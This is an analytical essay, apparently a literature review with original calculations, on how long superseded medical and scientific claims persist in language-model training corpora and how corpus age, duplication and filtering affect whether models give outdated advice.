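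The adoption half-life, *H*, is the time it takes after a change of consensus for the share of new texts supporting the old position to fall by half. No study measures *H* directly, but several of the studies above allow a rough calculation.

For vitamin E, the share of citing papers that were favourable fell from 77 percent before the HOPE trial to 50 percent about 5.5 years after it. An exponential decline at that rate would halve the share in 8.7 years, but most of the fall came early. If the slower pace of 2001 to 2005 continued, the share would reach half its original level about 13 years after the trial.

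These figures leave out authors who dropped the claim by no longer citing the 1993 studies. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled a third of the citing papers from 1997, half of those from 2001 and all of those from 2005, so their samples represent about 123, 64 and 28 favourable papers. If citations had declined only as they did for other articles from the same journal and year, the 123 would have fallen to about 72 by 2005. The actual 28 is 39 percent of that, equivalent to halving every four years after HOPE. This estimated rate is probably too fast, since some authors may have kept recommending vitamin E while citing newer papers.

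In the main model of Clark and colleagues, the logarithm of a paper's citations drops by 0.15 after a failed replication and by another 0.09 each year. Citations reach half of their expected level when

0.15 + 0.09*t* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

which gives *t* ≈ 6 years. Their alternative models give anything from about 4 to 16 years.

| Evidence | Estimated *H* |
|---|---|
| Vitamin E, number of favourable papers | 4 years |
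| 228 failed replications, all citations | 6 years |
| Vitamin E, favourable share of citing papers | 9 to 13 years |
| Smiling and cartoons, favourable share | about 10 years, if the early decline continues |
| Beta-carotene, favourable share | more than 10 years |
| Self-control, favourable share | no clear decline |

The beta-carotene estimate is a lower limit. A decade after the trials, 62.5 percent of citing papers were still favourable, so the favourable share had not yet halved even if it was 100 percent before the trials.

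A reasonable range for the half-life *H* is 5 to 15 years, with 10 as a convenient middle value. For any particular claim, 10 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A single half-life may also be the wrong description, because the vitamin E share fell quickly and then levelled off, as it would if some authors changed their minds at once and others never did.

These estimates all come from academic papers, whose authors are supposed to check the literature. Writers of web pages might adopt a new guideline faster, because they can copy it from an official site, or slower, because no reviewer will object if they copy an old one. The cases also come from only two fields, too few to test whether *H* is shorter where citation half-life is shorter. Within medicine alone, the estimates range from 4 years to more than 10.

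## What share of superseded claims should a training corpus contain?

Ten years after experts drop a claim, about 82 percent of the scholarly text and about 44 percent of the web text on the question should still state it. These figures assume an adoption half-life *H* of 5 years, the fast end of the range estimated from medicine and psychology. No published study appears to have made this prediction, so the formula, the worked cases and the four predictions below are original calculations, not established results.

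### Stock and flow

A training corpus holds whatever people have written up to the day of collection and left online, whereas *H* describes only the texts written in any one year. If *H* is 5, a quarter of the texts written in the tenth year after a change of consensus still take the old position. But the corpus also holds everything left online from before the change, when nearly everyone took the old position.

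Publishers seldom update old web pages when advice changes. *Credibility, Accuracy, and Comprehensiveness of Internet-Based Information About Low Back Pain*, a systematic review, covers 79 websites. Only 25 showed an update after NICE, which issues treatment guidelines in England, published its guidelines on back pain. Another 18 carried an earlier date, and 36 gave no date. *The Evolution of Web-based Medical Information on Sore Throat* followed 34 pages from 1998 to 2001. Six disappeared, and only one changed much in how completely or accurately it covered the recommended treatment.

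### Deriving the old share

Suppose the amount of text on some question doubles every *D* years and the consensus changes at time 0. If the amount of text at that moment is one unit, the total after *t* years is e^(*gt*), where *g* = ln 2/*D*.

New text at time *s* therefore arrives at the rate *g* · e^(*gs*). A fraction e^(−*as*) of it still states the old claim, where *a* = ln 2/*H*. After *T* years, the old text consists of the original unit plus everything that late adopters have added:

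1 + ∫₀ᵀ *g* · e^(*gs*) · e^(−*as*) d*s* = 1 + *g* · (e^((*g*−*a*)*T*) − 1) / (*g* − *a*).

Dividing this by the total, e^(*gT*), gives the old share:

*S* = [*g* · e^(−*aT*) − *a* · e^(−*gT*)] / (*g* − *a*).

When *a* equals *g*, this expression becomes zero divided by zero, but the integral is *gT*, so *S* = (1 + *gT*) · e^(−*gT*).

The same formula is easier to use with the doubling time and the half-life in place of the rates:

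*S* = [*D* · 2^(−*T*/*D*) − *H* · 2^(−*T*/*H*)] / (*D* − *H*).

Swapping the doubling time *D* and the adoption half-life *H* doesn't change the old claim's share of the corpus. A corpus that doubles every 15 years with an adoption half-life of 5 years has the same share as one that doubles every 5 years with an adoption half-life of 15. After enough time, the term with the shorter period becomes negligible, and the longer period determines how fast the old claim's share falls.

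### Scholarly text and web text

A reasonable doubling time for scholarly text is 15 years. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and found that the total number of publications doubles every 17.3 years. *A Century of Science* (2017) gives a doubling time of 12 years for the number of papers published annually. Under steady exponential growth, the annual number and the total double at the same rate.

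With *D* = 15, *H* = 5 and *T* = 10, the two powers of two are 0.63 and 0.25, so

*S* = (15 × 0.63 − 5 × 0.25) / (15 − 5) = 0.82.

Ten years after the change, 82 percent of the stock is out of date. Text from before the change makes up 63 points of this, and late adopters account for the other 19. Even if every author had switched on the first day, 63 percent would still be out of date. The outdated share falls below half after about 23 years. The exact doubling time has little effect on the ten-year figure, which is 78 percent with a doubling time of 12 years and 84 percent with one of 17.3 years.

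Web text is much younger. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated that 92 percent of the pages in a 2019 web corpus dated from 2011 or later, which is roughly what a doubling time of 2.5 years would produce. Now the calculation is

*S* = (2.5 × 0.0625 − 5 × 0.25) / (2.5 − 5) = 0.44,

and the share drops below half after about 9 years. Instant adoption would have cut it to 6 percent. So about six in every seven web texts that state the old claim date from after experts had dropped it.

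| Years since the change | New texts with the old claim | Old share, scholarly text | Old share, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| 5 | 50% | 94% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 82% | 44% |
| 20 | 6% | 56% | 12% |
| 30 | 2% | 37% | 3% |

In both cases, the share of superseded claims falls slowly at first because there is little new text and most of it repeats the old claim. Two years after a change, 94 percent of the text on the question is still out of date, even in a corpus of fast-growing web text.

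The formula has no term for pages that disappear, as the six sore-throat pages did. If pages with the old claim and pages with the new one disappear at the same rate, the losses have the same effect as faster growth, since they remove more of the older text. An estimate of *D* from the ages of surviving pages already accounts for this. The old share would be lower than the formula gives only if owners were more likely to delete pages with outdated advice.

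### Copies, silence and earlier doubts

Web corpora often contain the same text several times. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports many copies and old versions of Wikipedia articles that developers' deduplication filters had missed. In one corpus, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, although its developers had included a complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

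Suppose every text stating the old claim appears twice and every other text once. In the web case, the ratio of old to new goes from 44:56 to 88:56, which raises the old share from 44 to about 61 percent. The old share then takes about 12 years to fall below half, instead of 9. If only the texts written before the change appeared twice, the old share would rise only to 47 percent, because few of the texts stating the old claim predate the change.

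A more serious problem is the assumption that people keep writing about the question, when many experts move on once they have settled it. By 2006 the two studies that had supported vitamin E received 20 percent as many citations a year as at their peak in 1997, according to Tatsioni and colleagues. For all articles from the same journal and year, the figure was 55 percent. Researchers who stopped citing the studies did not necessarily write anything against vitamin E, and their silence does not reduce the old claims' share of a corpus.

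If the yearly output on a question stopped growing when the consensus changed and stayed level from then on, the old share after ten years would be 66 percent instead of 44 for web text, and 85 percent instead of 82 for scholarly text. If writing on the question stopped, the old share would stay at 100 percent. A public controversy lowers the old share when it produces a burst of text against the old claim, as happened with the retracted paper on vaccines and autism.

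The formula also starts from complete agreement, which is rare. Even before the main vitamin E trial, only 77 percent of the citing papers were favourable. If a fraction *p* of the text supported the old claim at the start, and support among new texts declines from that level, the share is *p* times the formula's result. With *p* = 0.77, the ten-year figures become 63 percent for scholarly text and 34 percent for web text.

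### Where citation half-life comes in

Citation half-life does not appear in the formula, but it has two components, the doubling time and the half-life of real ageing. Only the doubling time affects the old share, because a paper stays in the corpus after people stop citing it.

Two fields can therefore have the same citation half-life but different old shares. For example, under the growth correction, a field whose literature doubles every 15 years and whose papers have a true aging half-life of 7.5 years has a citation half-life of 5 years. So does a field whose literature doubles every 7.5 years and whose papers have a true aging half-life of 15 years. Ten years after a change, with *H* = 5, the old share is 82 percent in the first field and 69 percent in the second.

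Using the citation half-life in place of *D* would also give the wrong answer, because real ageing makes the half-life shorter than the doubling time. With the 5.5 years that Larivière and colleagues found for medicine, the old share after ten years would be only 62 percent.

Measured doubling times give the idea little support. Bornmann and colleagues found doubling times of 14.0 years for the life sciences, including medicine, and 12.9 years for the physical and technical sciences. With *H* = 5, these give ten-year old shares of 81 and 80 percent. The one-point difference would be almost impossible to detect in a model's answers. It is also the opposite of what the idea predicts, because the natural sciences and engineering have a longer citation half-life than medicine but a slightly lower old share. The comparison is rough because the two studies divide up the sciences differently.

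The adoption half-life has a much greater effect, particularly on the web. The next table keeps *T* at 10 years and changes only *H*.

| Adoption half-life *H* | Old share, scholarly text | Old share, web text |
|---|---|---|
| Instant adoption | 63% | 6% |
| 2.5 years | 74% | 24% |
| 5 years | 82% | 44% |
| 10 years | 89% | 65% |
| 15 years | 92% | 74% |

Scholarly text grows so slowly that most of it predates the change in advice, regardless of what authors write afterward. On the web, text from before the change soon becomes a small minority, so the share of text giving the old advice depends almost entirely on how long people keep writing it. With *H* = 10, the middle of the estimated range, that share takes about 14 years to fall below half on the web.

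Citation half-life might still be useful if it predicted *H*, but there are too few estimates of *H* to test this. Even if the two were clearly linked among researchers, the link might not hold for the people who write most web pages, who may never have read a journal in the field.

### From old share to answers

The effect of a 44 percent old share depends on how the model chooses between competing answers. With frequency matching, the model gives each answer in proportion to how often it occurs in the training text. If asked the same question 100 times, a model trained on the web text would give the old advice about 44 times, and one trained on the scholarly text about 82 times.

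A model can also give its most likely answer every time. It would then never give the old advice in the web case and always give it in the scholarly case. Doubling the copies of the old web texts would make it always give the old advice in the web case too, because the old share would rise from 44 to 61 percent. Such a model would switch to the new advice when the old share falls below half, at 9 years in the web case and 23 years in the scholarly case.

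Many systems fall in between. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours likelier answers. At a temperature of 1, it samples according to the model's probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, it always picks the likeliest answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two one-word answers. With a 44 percent share of superseded claims, the system would then give old advice 38 percent of the time, and with an 82 percent share, it would do so 95 percent of the time.

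Theory gives some reason to expect base models, which have had only pretraining, to come close to frequency matching. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that an overconfident model could reduce its training penalty with a simple adjustment, so training should already have made that adjustment. They found that base models were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers: when 70 percent of a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, that answer was correct about 70 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this pattern. But calibration describes accuracy across many questions, so it does not prove that a model matches the corpus on any one of them.

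Models trained on contradictions provide more direct evidence. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL learned pairs of conflicting facts and gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems with both correct solutions and solutions that followed a consistent false rule. When 60 percent of the solutions were false, the models assigned the false one a higher probability in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent were false, they did so in 90 percent. Even in this simple setting, the more common solution did not always receive the higher probability, as it would have from a model that had learned the proportions perfectly.

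Finished chatbots concentrate on one answer far more than frequency matching would produce. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, each asking for a member of a category, such as a tree or a tool. On average, the most popular answer made up 63 percent of responses. It would have made up 12 percent if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is.

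However, the most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. Word frequency is a crude guide to how often people name something as an example of a tree, but the result suggests that a chatbot's most frequent answer may not always be the one that appears most often in its training text. Later training might make a model give the new advice even when the old advice is more common, or the old advice even when the new is more common.

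### Four predictions

If the old share affects what models recommend, four things should follow.

1. **The more recent the change of consensus, the more often a model gives outdated advice.** The relevant interval runs from the change to the collection of the corpus, not to the day someone asks the question. With *H* = 5 and frequency matching, a model trained on web text would give the old advice 75 percent of the time for a change 5 years before collection and 12 percent of the time for one 20 years before. A model that always gives its likeliest answer would show a sudden switch at about 9 years instead.

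2. **Fields with longer citation half-lives give rise to more outdated advice.** A fair test would compare changes of the same age, since a field that revises its advice often will have more recent changes. This is the original hypothesis, and the formula gives it the weakest support of the four. It holds only if a longer half-life reflects slower growth or goes with slower adoption, and on the web slower growth in a field's journals may have no effect at all.

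3. **Where someone can count the old share, outdated answers rise with it.** This needs a model with a public training corpus. Frequency matching would put the results along a straight line, so that a question with an old share of 30 percent gets outdated answers 30 percent of the time. Choosing the likeliest answer would produce a jump at 50 percent. Counting is at least a plausible approach, because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model's chance of recalling a fact rises steadily with the logarithm of how often the fact occurs in the corpus.

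4. **While old text outnumbers new text, models recall the old version of a claim at least as well as the new one.** A model that had simply failed to learn about a topic would do badly on both versions. If the old share is responsible, the model should know the old version well.

The conditions for the fourth prediction occur in real corpora. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Earlier reviews were more common in the data than later ones.

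An experiment on simpler facts fits the prediction. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had two base versions of OLMo 2 complete sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models' training data ended in 2023. They gave the answer that was correct at that time in only 4 percent of cases, an answer that had been correct earlier in 81 percent, and one that had never been correct in the other 15 percent.

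Facts about the latest host or winner are an extreme case, because they change every few years and little text has accumulated about the newest one. They also have many earlier answers, while a practice that has been replaced usually has one. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the same models gave the current answer 25 percent of the time and declined to answer 54 percent of the time, so what they told users depended on fine-tuning as well as the corpus.

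## How old is the text that models are trained on?

Most web text is only a few years old when a crawler saves it. It can be much older by the time a model is trained on it, because developers combine crawls from many years. The available measurements give the age of pages, not of the claims on them, so researchers can use them to check the growth rate in the old-share formula but not the old share.

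### Dating a web page

Few web pages carry a reliable date of writing, so Dodge and colleagues instead used the date when the Internet Archive, which has saved web pages since 1996, first recorded each page. They looked up a million randomly chosen addresses from C4, a corpus built from a single crawl in April 2019. By this measure, 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 or later.

If the amount of text doubles every *D* years, the share older than *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*D*). Setting this share to 8 percent gives

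*D* = *t* / log₂(1/0.08) = *t* / 3.64.

From the start of 2011 to April 2019 is 8.3 years, which makes the doubling time 2.3 years. Dodge and colleagues also call this period "the last decade", and a full ten years would make the doubling time 2.7 years. The choice matters little, because with an adoption half-life of 5 years, the old share ten years after a change is 42 percent with the shorter doubling time and 45 percent with the longer one.

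The missing pages matter more, because the archive had recorded only about 65 percent of the addresses in C4 and the 92 percent figure covers only those. If all the missing pages dated from 2011 or later, the doubling time would be 1.9 years and the old share 39 percent. If they were all older, the figures would be 6.3 years and 65 percent. The truth is probably nearer the first case, since older pages have had more time to be archived.

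The dates can be wrong in either direction. The archive may find a page long after its owner put it up, so *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which applies the same method to the addresses of images, treats the date as the latest on which the page could have appeared. But if the owner rewrites the page afterwards, the text in the corpus is newer than the date. A new page can also hold old text. For example, Google Patents, the website that contributes most to C4, includes scans of old paper filings.

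Some web servers send a "Last-Modified" time with each page, which provides another source of dates. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found this time on about 17 percent of pages in Common Crawl, the public archive of web crawls from which C4 and most similar corpora come. In a sample from 2023, 53 percent of the times matched the time of the crawl exactly, and 70 percent were within three seconds of it, because the servers were generating the pages on request. If the dates were accurate, the web would be doubling in size about every three months.

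### Scholarly text in the mix

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared the dates of documents in several corpora. They had reliable publication dates for two collections of academic papers, S2ORC and peS2o. For the web corpora, they sampled 10,000 documents from each and used either the first archive date or the date the document entered the corpus, whichever was earlier. An old page that the archive had missed was therefore dated to when it entered the corpus, which makes these corpora look younger than they are.

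As of September 2023, documents from the previous five years dominated two of the web corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. Other web corpora had a larger share from the early 2010s and before. The academic collections went back much further and included a noticeable fraction of papers from before the internet. This fits the assumption that scholarly text grows more slowly than web text.

The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data is academic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts that share at 28 percent for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 2.5 percent for Meta's first LLaMA model. If the rest of the data has the same share of old text as web text, the ten-year shares of 82 percent for scholarly text and 44 percent for web text combine to 55 percent for GPT-J and 45 percent for LLaMA. A model that always gives the more common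 answer would then give the old advice if trained on GPT-J's mix and the new advice if trained on LLaMA's. Academic text would probably affect answers to medical questions more than these averages suggest, because papers discuss medicine more than most web pages do.

### Many crawls in one corpus

C4 comes from one crawl, but newer corpora combine dozens. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three of the newer ones: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (ending in 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022). They sorted the documents by the year they were crawled, not the year they were written, and found that vocabulary, grammar and subject matter all drifted steadily away from those of 2013.

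Some of the drift comes from changes in the crawler. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl began following links from a list of a million popular sites. That year, the number of different hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. A corpus can therefore grow because the crawler reaches more of the web, even if people are writing no faster.

Thomas and colleagues also trained a small model on each year's crawls and tested it on every other year. Predictions became steadily worse as the gap between training and test years grew, especially when models trained on older crawls were tested on newer ones. So the differences between crawls are large enough for models to learn.

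Combining crawls from different years makes a corpus much older than any figure from C4 suggests. Suppose a corpus takes equal amounts of text from one crawl at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025, and each crawl has the age profile implied by a doubling time of 2.5 years. At the end of 2025, the median document in the last crawl is 2.5 years old, but the median document in the whole corpus is about nine years old.

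The effect on the share of old advice is just as large. Suppose experts changed their advice at the end of 2015 and the adoption half-life is 5 years. The first three crawls then contain only the old advice, and in the other ten its share falls from 98 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2025. The average over all thirteen crawls is 78 percent, close to the figure for scholarly text.

Thompson reports that the crawls from 2019 and 2023 overlap by less than 0.4 percent, so removing repeated pages would probably not bring the corpus much closer to 44 percent. The assumption of equal amounts of text from each crawl is less secure, since crawls grew from 54 terabytes in 2019 to 98 in 2023. A real corpus of this kind probably falls between 44 and 78 percent.

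Thomas and colleagues estimated that the amount of AI-generated text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. If models repeat superseded advice, some of this new text will contain outdated claims, which will lengthen the adoption half-life on the web.

### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a cutoff date, after which no text was included in their model's training data. Cheng and colleagues instead looked for the version of a frequently revised text that a model predicts best. They call the date of that version the effective cutoff.

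Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the text. If a model gave every one of those tokens a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Text that resembles text that appeared often in training has a low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the most extreme 5 percent of results and averaged the rest for each month. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month with the lowest average.

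GPT-J and two other model families trained on a corpus called the Pile best matched the version of Wikipedia from March 2020, which is the date of the copy in the Pile. The models trained on RedPajama best matched versions from mid-2019, even though their developers had included a copy from March 2023.

Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama training corpus were versions from before 2023, and most of these came from web crawls. To count them, Cheng and colleagues retrieved up to ten similar documents for each article and matched each document to the monthly version of the article that it could be turned into with the fewest edits. The figure covers only the most edited articles, which probably also attract the most copies, so it may be lower for Wikipedia as a whole.

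Developers do try to remove copies, but near-duplicates often survive:

- The developers of a corpus called RefinedWeb excluded everything from Wikipedia's own site. Copies on other sites remained, and a model trained only on this corpus still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia, around January 2020.
- C4's filter was supposed to keep only one copy of any passage of three sentences, but it missed documents that differed only in their spacing.
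- RedPajama's filter worked paragraph by paragraph and still left some exact copies of whole documents.

Results for news articles matched the models' stated cutoffs. Cheng and colleagues tested several models on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month up to July 2020, and perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web crawls ended. Newspapers do not rewrite the same article every month, so few older versions exist alongside the latest one.

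### What year does a model think it is?

van Adrichem and colleagues estimated cutoffs from verb tenses instead. They gave 13 base models the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and compared the probabilities of past verbs such as "was" with those of present and future ones such as "is" and "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the model's implied current year. On average it was 0.85 years from the end of the training data, while the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years.

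| Model | End of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | early 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

The two results are consistent. Hardly anyone writing in 2015 described 2022 in the past tense, so a small amount of recent text is enough to teach a model that 2022 is in the past. But an old version of an encyclopedia article competes directly with the new one. Advice is more like the article, so a model can correctly identify the year as 2023 and still have learned mostly from pages that give the recommendations of 2010.

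The years the text mentions also tend to be old. In the two stages of OLMo 2's pretraining data, the most common years in phrases such as "In 2008" were 2008 and 2010, although the data ran to 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues had the base models complete sentences about the current year, the average answers were between 2011 and 2016. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed the answer to 2023.

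That correction may not extend to everything else the model learned. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, trained a model on each, and fine-tuned all of them on the same dated tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. Even after fine-tuning, models did worse the further their pretraining data was from the year of the test. They lost about 0.4 points on average for each year of mismatch, compared with 2.8 points for each year of mismatch in the fine-tuning data. The tasks did not involve giving advice, so the results show only that the age of a pretraining corpus can affect a model's performance after later training.

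### Counting mentions of medical reviews

*Facts Fade Fast* comes closer to counting claims by searching for the titles of 16,501 Cochrane reviews in Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. Both the mean and the median number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. The paper's explanation is that older reviews have had longer to spread through the web.

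This is good evidence that older medical research takes up more of the corpus, but mentioning a review's title is not the same as asserting its verdict. The title may appear in a reference list, a database, or a passage explaining that the evidence has changed. Most of the 16,501 reviews had also not been superseded, since 12,122 had never been updated. The other 4,379 were versions of 1,535 reviews, and the verdict changed in only 512 of those 1,535.

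Even for these 512, title counts may not separate the old verdict from the new one. One review examined whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 version found too little evidence to say, and the 2019 version found that they may help a little. If both versions had the same title, a search for it would give the same count for each, however many passages supported either verdict. If the title had changed, the counts would distinguish the versions but not show which passages supported their verdicts. *Facts Fade Fast* does not report how many updated reviews kept their titles.

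### Filters, copies and weights

Before training on a crawl, developers discard pages that look low-quality, remove duplicates and repeat the sources they value. Each step can change the ratio of old to new claims, though few developers consider the age of advice when choosing these steps.

Quality filters usually score a page by how closely it resembles a reference set such as Wikipedia and books. Longpre and colleagues found that one widely used filter gave low scores to biomedical papers, other academic text and computer code, and lower scores to more recent versions of C4. A strict threshold would therefore tend to lower the share of old text by removing scholarly text, but raise it by removing more of the newest web text. For image captions, however, *Who's in and who's out?* reports that newer items were somewhat more likely to pass.

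Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed from year to year. But these scores cover only documents that had already passed a filter, so the averages would look much the same even if the filter had rejected far more pages from some years than from others.

Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama had exact copies, but found none in C4. Much of this duplication is irrelevant to advice. For example, the most repeated document in RedPajama, with over 200,000 copies, is a template for entries about plant names. Duplication raises an old claim's share of the text only if pages with that claim are copied more often than pages with the new one, and nobody appears to have measured whether they are.

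Deliberately repeating recent text in the training data can make a model more current. The Pile includes a 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which is largely why models trained on it match that version so closely. Cheng and colleagues found that the match was less sharp and shifted to an earlier date in models trained on a deduplicated Pile. The order of the training data may matter too. OLMo 2 finishes pretraining on a smaller, curated set of documents, and during this stage the year implied by its verb tenses moved forward by two years.

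The equivalent for advice would be to repeat pages that give the new recommendation. If 44 percent of pages give the old one, including each page with the new one three times would reduce the old share to 21 percent. But the developer would need to know which pages are right, and usually knows only when a crawler saved them.

Selecting by date is easier but less effective. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all of FineWeb up to a given year with models trained on only the latest five years of crawls. The shorter window usually gave better predictions of the next year's web pages and biomedical text, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. In the example of thirteen equal crawls, keeping only the last five would reduce the old share from 78 to 56 percent. If the developer could date every page in the 2025 crawl and kept only those written in the previous five years, a third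 of the remaining pages would still give the advice that experts dropped in 2015.

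## When a corpus holds both the old and the new claim, which does a model give?

A model tends to give the claim that more of its training text supports, although writing style, the order of training and the wording of the question can change the answer. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of superseded advice in a corpus and then asked the resulting models for advice. The closest experiments use mathematical problems, invented people and holders of public office, topics on which researchers know exactly which answer is old or false.

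Frequency matching gives a baseline for these experiments. If a model gives an answer much more or less often than the answer appears in the training data, something besides the old claim's share of the corpus must be affecting how often the model gives it.

### Frequency and recall

A model can give the new claim only if it has learned it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* measures how much text that takes, using 1,197 simple facts, such as the location of France's capital, in 12 languages. The researchers counted the documents in OLMo's public training corpus that mention both a fact's subject and its answer, then checked whether the model could supply the answer.

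After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93. The correlation was weak at 10,000 steps but strong by 30,000. The model recalled some facts despite their rarity, mostly in languages other than English, because it had learned the same facts from English text.

The researchers also tried to predict recall from a simple cutoff. In English, the best rule predicted that the model would recall a fact if at least 108 documents contained it, and was right 82 percent of the time. Predicting success every time would have done almost as well, because the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts.

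Each of these facts has one correct answer, so the study shows how a model learns a fact but not how it chooses between two versions. Recall improves with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 100 documents to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If 1,000 pages give a new recommendation and 10,000 give the old one, a model could probably recall either, but it is unclear which one it would give.

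Frequency predicts that choice less well. In Parikh's survey of 105 models, the models tended to give more common words more often, but the average rank correlation within a category was only 0.30. When the models had to name a vegetable, only 4 of the 828 answers were "potato", even though it is a more common word than "carrot".

### Training on contradictions

Krestnikov's models provide a more direct test because they were trained only on contradictory text. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one false one. The false solutions contain random errors in one version of the corpus, while in another they apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

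Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct solution with one false solution, which overstates any preference for the truth. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model matches frequencies by giving the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model gives truth and error the same total probability. Krestnikov's measure avoids this by adding up all the errors that could have occurred:

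share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(error) over all possible errors].

A model that matches frequencies scores 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0 percent share, 9 points above frequency matching. Two other measures overstate this preference. The share would have been 77.6 percent if only the one error that appeared in the corpus were counted, and the correct solution won 87.4 percent of the usual pairwise comparisons. Three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the main corpus, partly because they gave some probability to errors that were not in their training data.

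With a single false rule, the correct solution lost its advantage. Its share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and closer to 50 when the two solutions were the same length. It stayed within one percentage point of 50 in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The result was similar when Krestnikov swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and the original paragraph won only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

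In the one exception, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct version's share rose to 55.6 percent in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear exactly which false rules escape filtering.

Krestnikov also trained models on corpora where random errors outnumbered correct solutions.

| Random errors per correct solution | Correct share under frequency matching | Correct share measured |
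|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

The correct solution won more often than its frequency in the corpus would predict in every case except against a single false rule. The false rule won most comparisons once it supplied most of the solutions.

The difference may depend on whether the model can predict the error. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which error the false solution contained. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share fell to 43.4 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for random errors. The correct solution was still almost twice as probable as the particular error in the corpus, so the model may have been less certain of its arithmetic without having adopted the false rule.

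### Old advice as a coherent rule

An old consensus is more like Krestnikov's single false rule than like a random error. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve advice. Pages that recommend regular password changes agree with one another and often give the same reason, so a model can learn to predict what they say. Misprinted drug doses would be closer to random errors. If a thousand pages each contained a different misprint, the correct dose would still stand out.

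If the comparison holds, training does not favour current advice just because it is right, and the share of texts giving the old advice matters a great deal. But nothing else in Krestnikov's main corpus contradicted the false rule, whereas real corpora contain other evidence. For example, a model that has learned how people choose replacement passwords might assign the old advice a lower probability.

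New advice may also be more scattered than the advice it replaces. Suppose 44 percent of pages still recommend regular password changes, as in the web example ten years after the consensus changed. Another 28 percent recommend changing a password only after a breach, and the remaining 28 percent recommend adding a second login step and no longer worrying about expiry. A model that always gives the most likely answer will give the old advice, although most pages advise against it.

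If the new advice is split evenly between two versions, the old answer remains the most likely until its share falls below a third. Under the same assumptions as before, that takes about 12 years on the web instead of 9. The split would not affect a model that matches frequencies, which would still give the old advice 44 percent of the time.

### Style and agreement with other sources

Early evidence suggests that models give some pages more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each set in a different style. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on equal numbers from each set, then checked which version of each fact had the higher probability under the model.

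Facts written in newspaper style beat those written like a novel 64 percent of the time and those written like social media posts 61 percent of the time. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Correctly spelled text beat misspelled text 60 percent of the time. If style had no effect, these figures would be close to 50 percent. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in another family of models.

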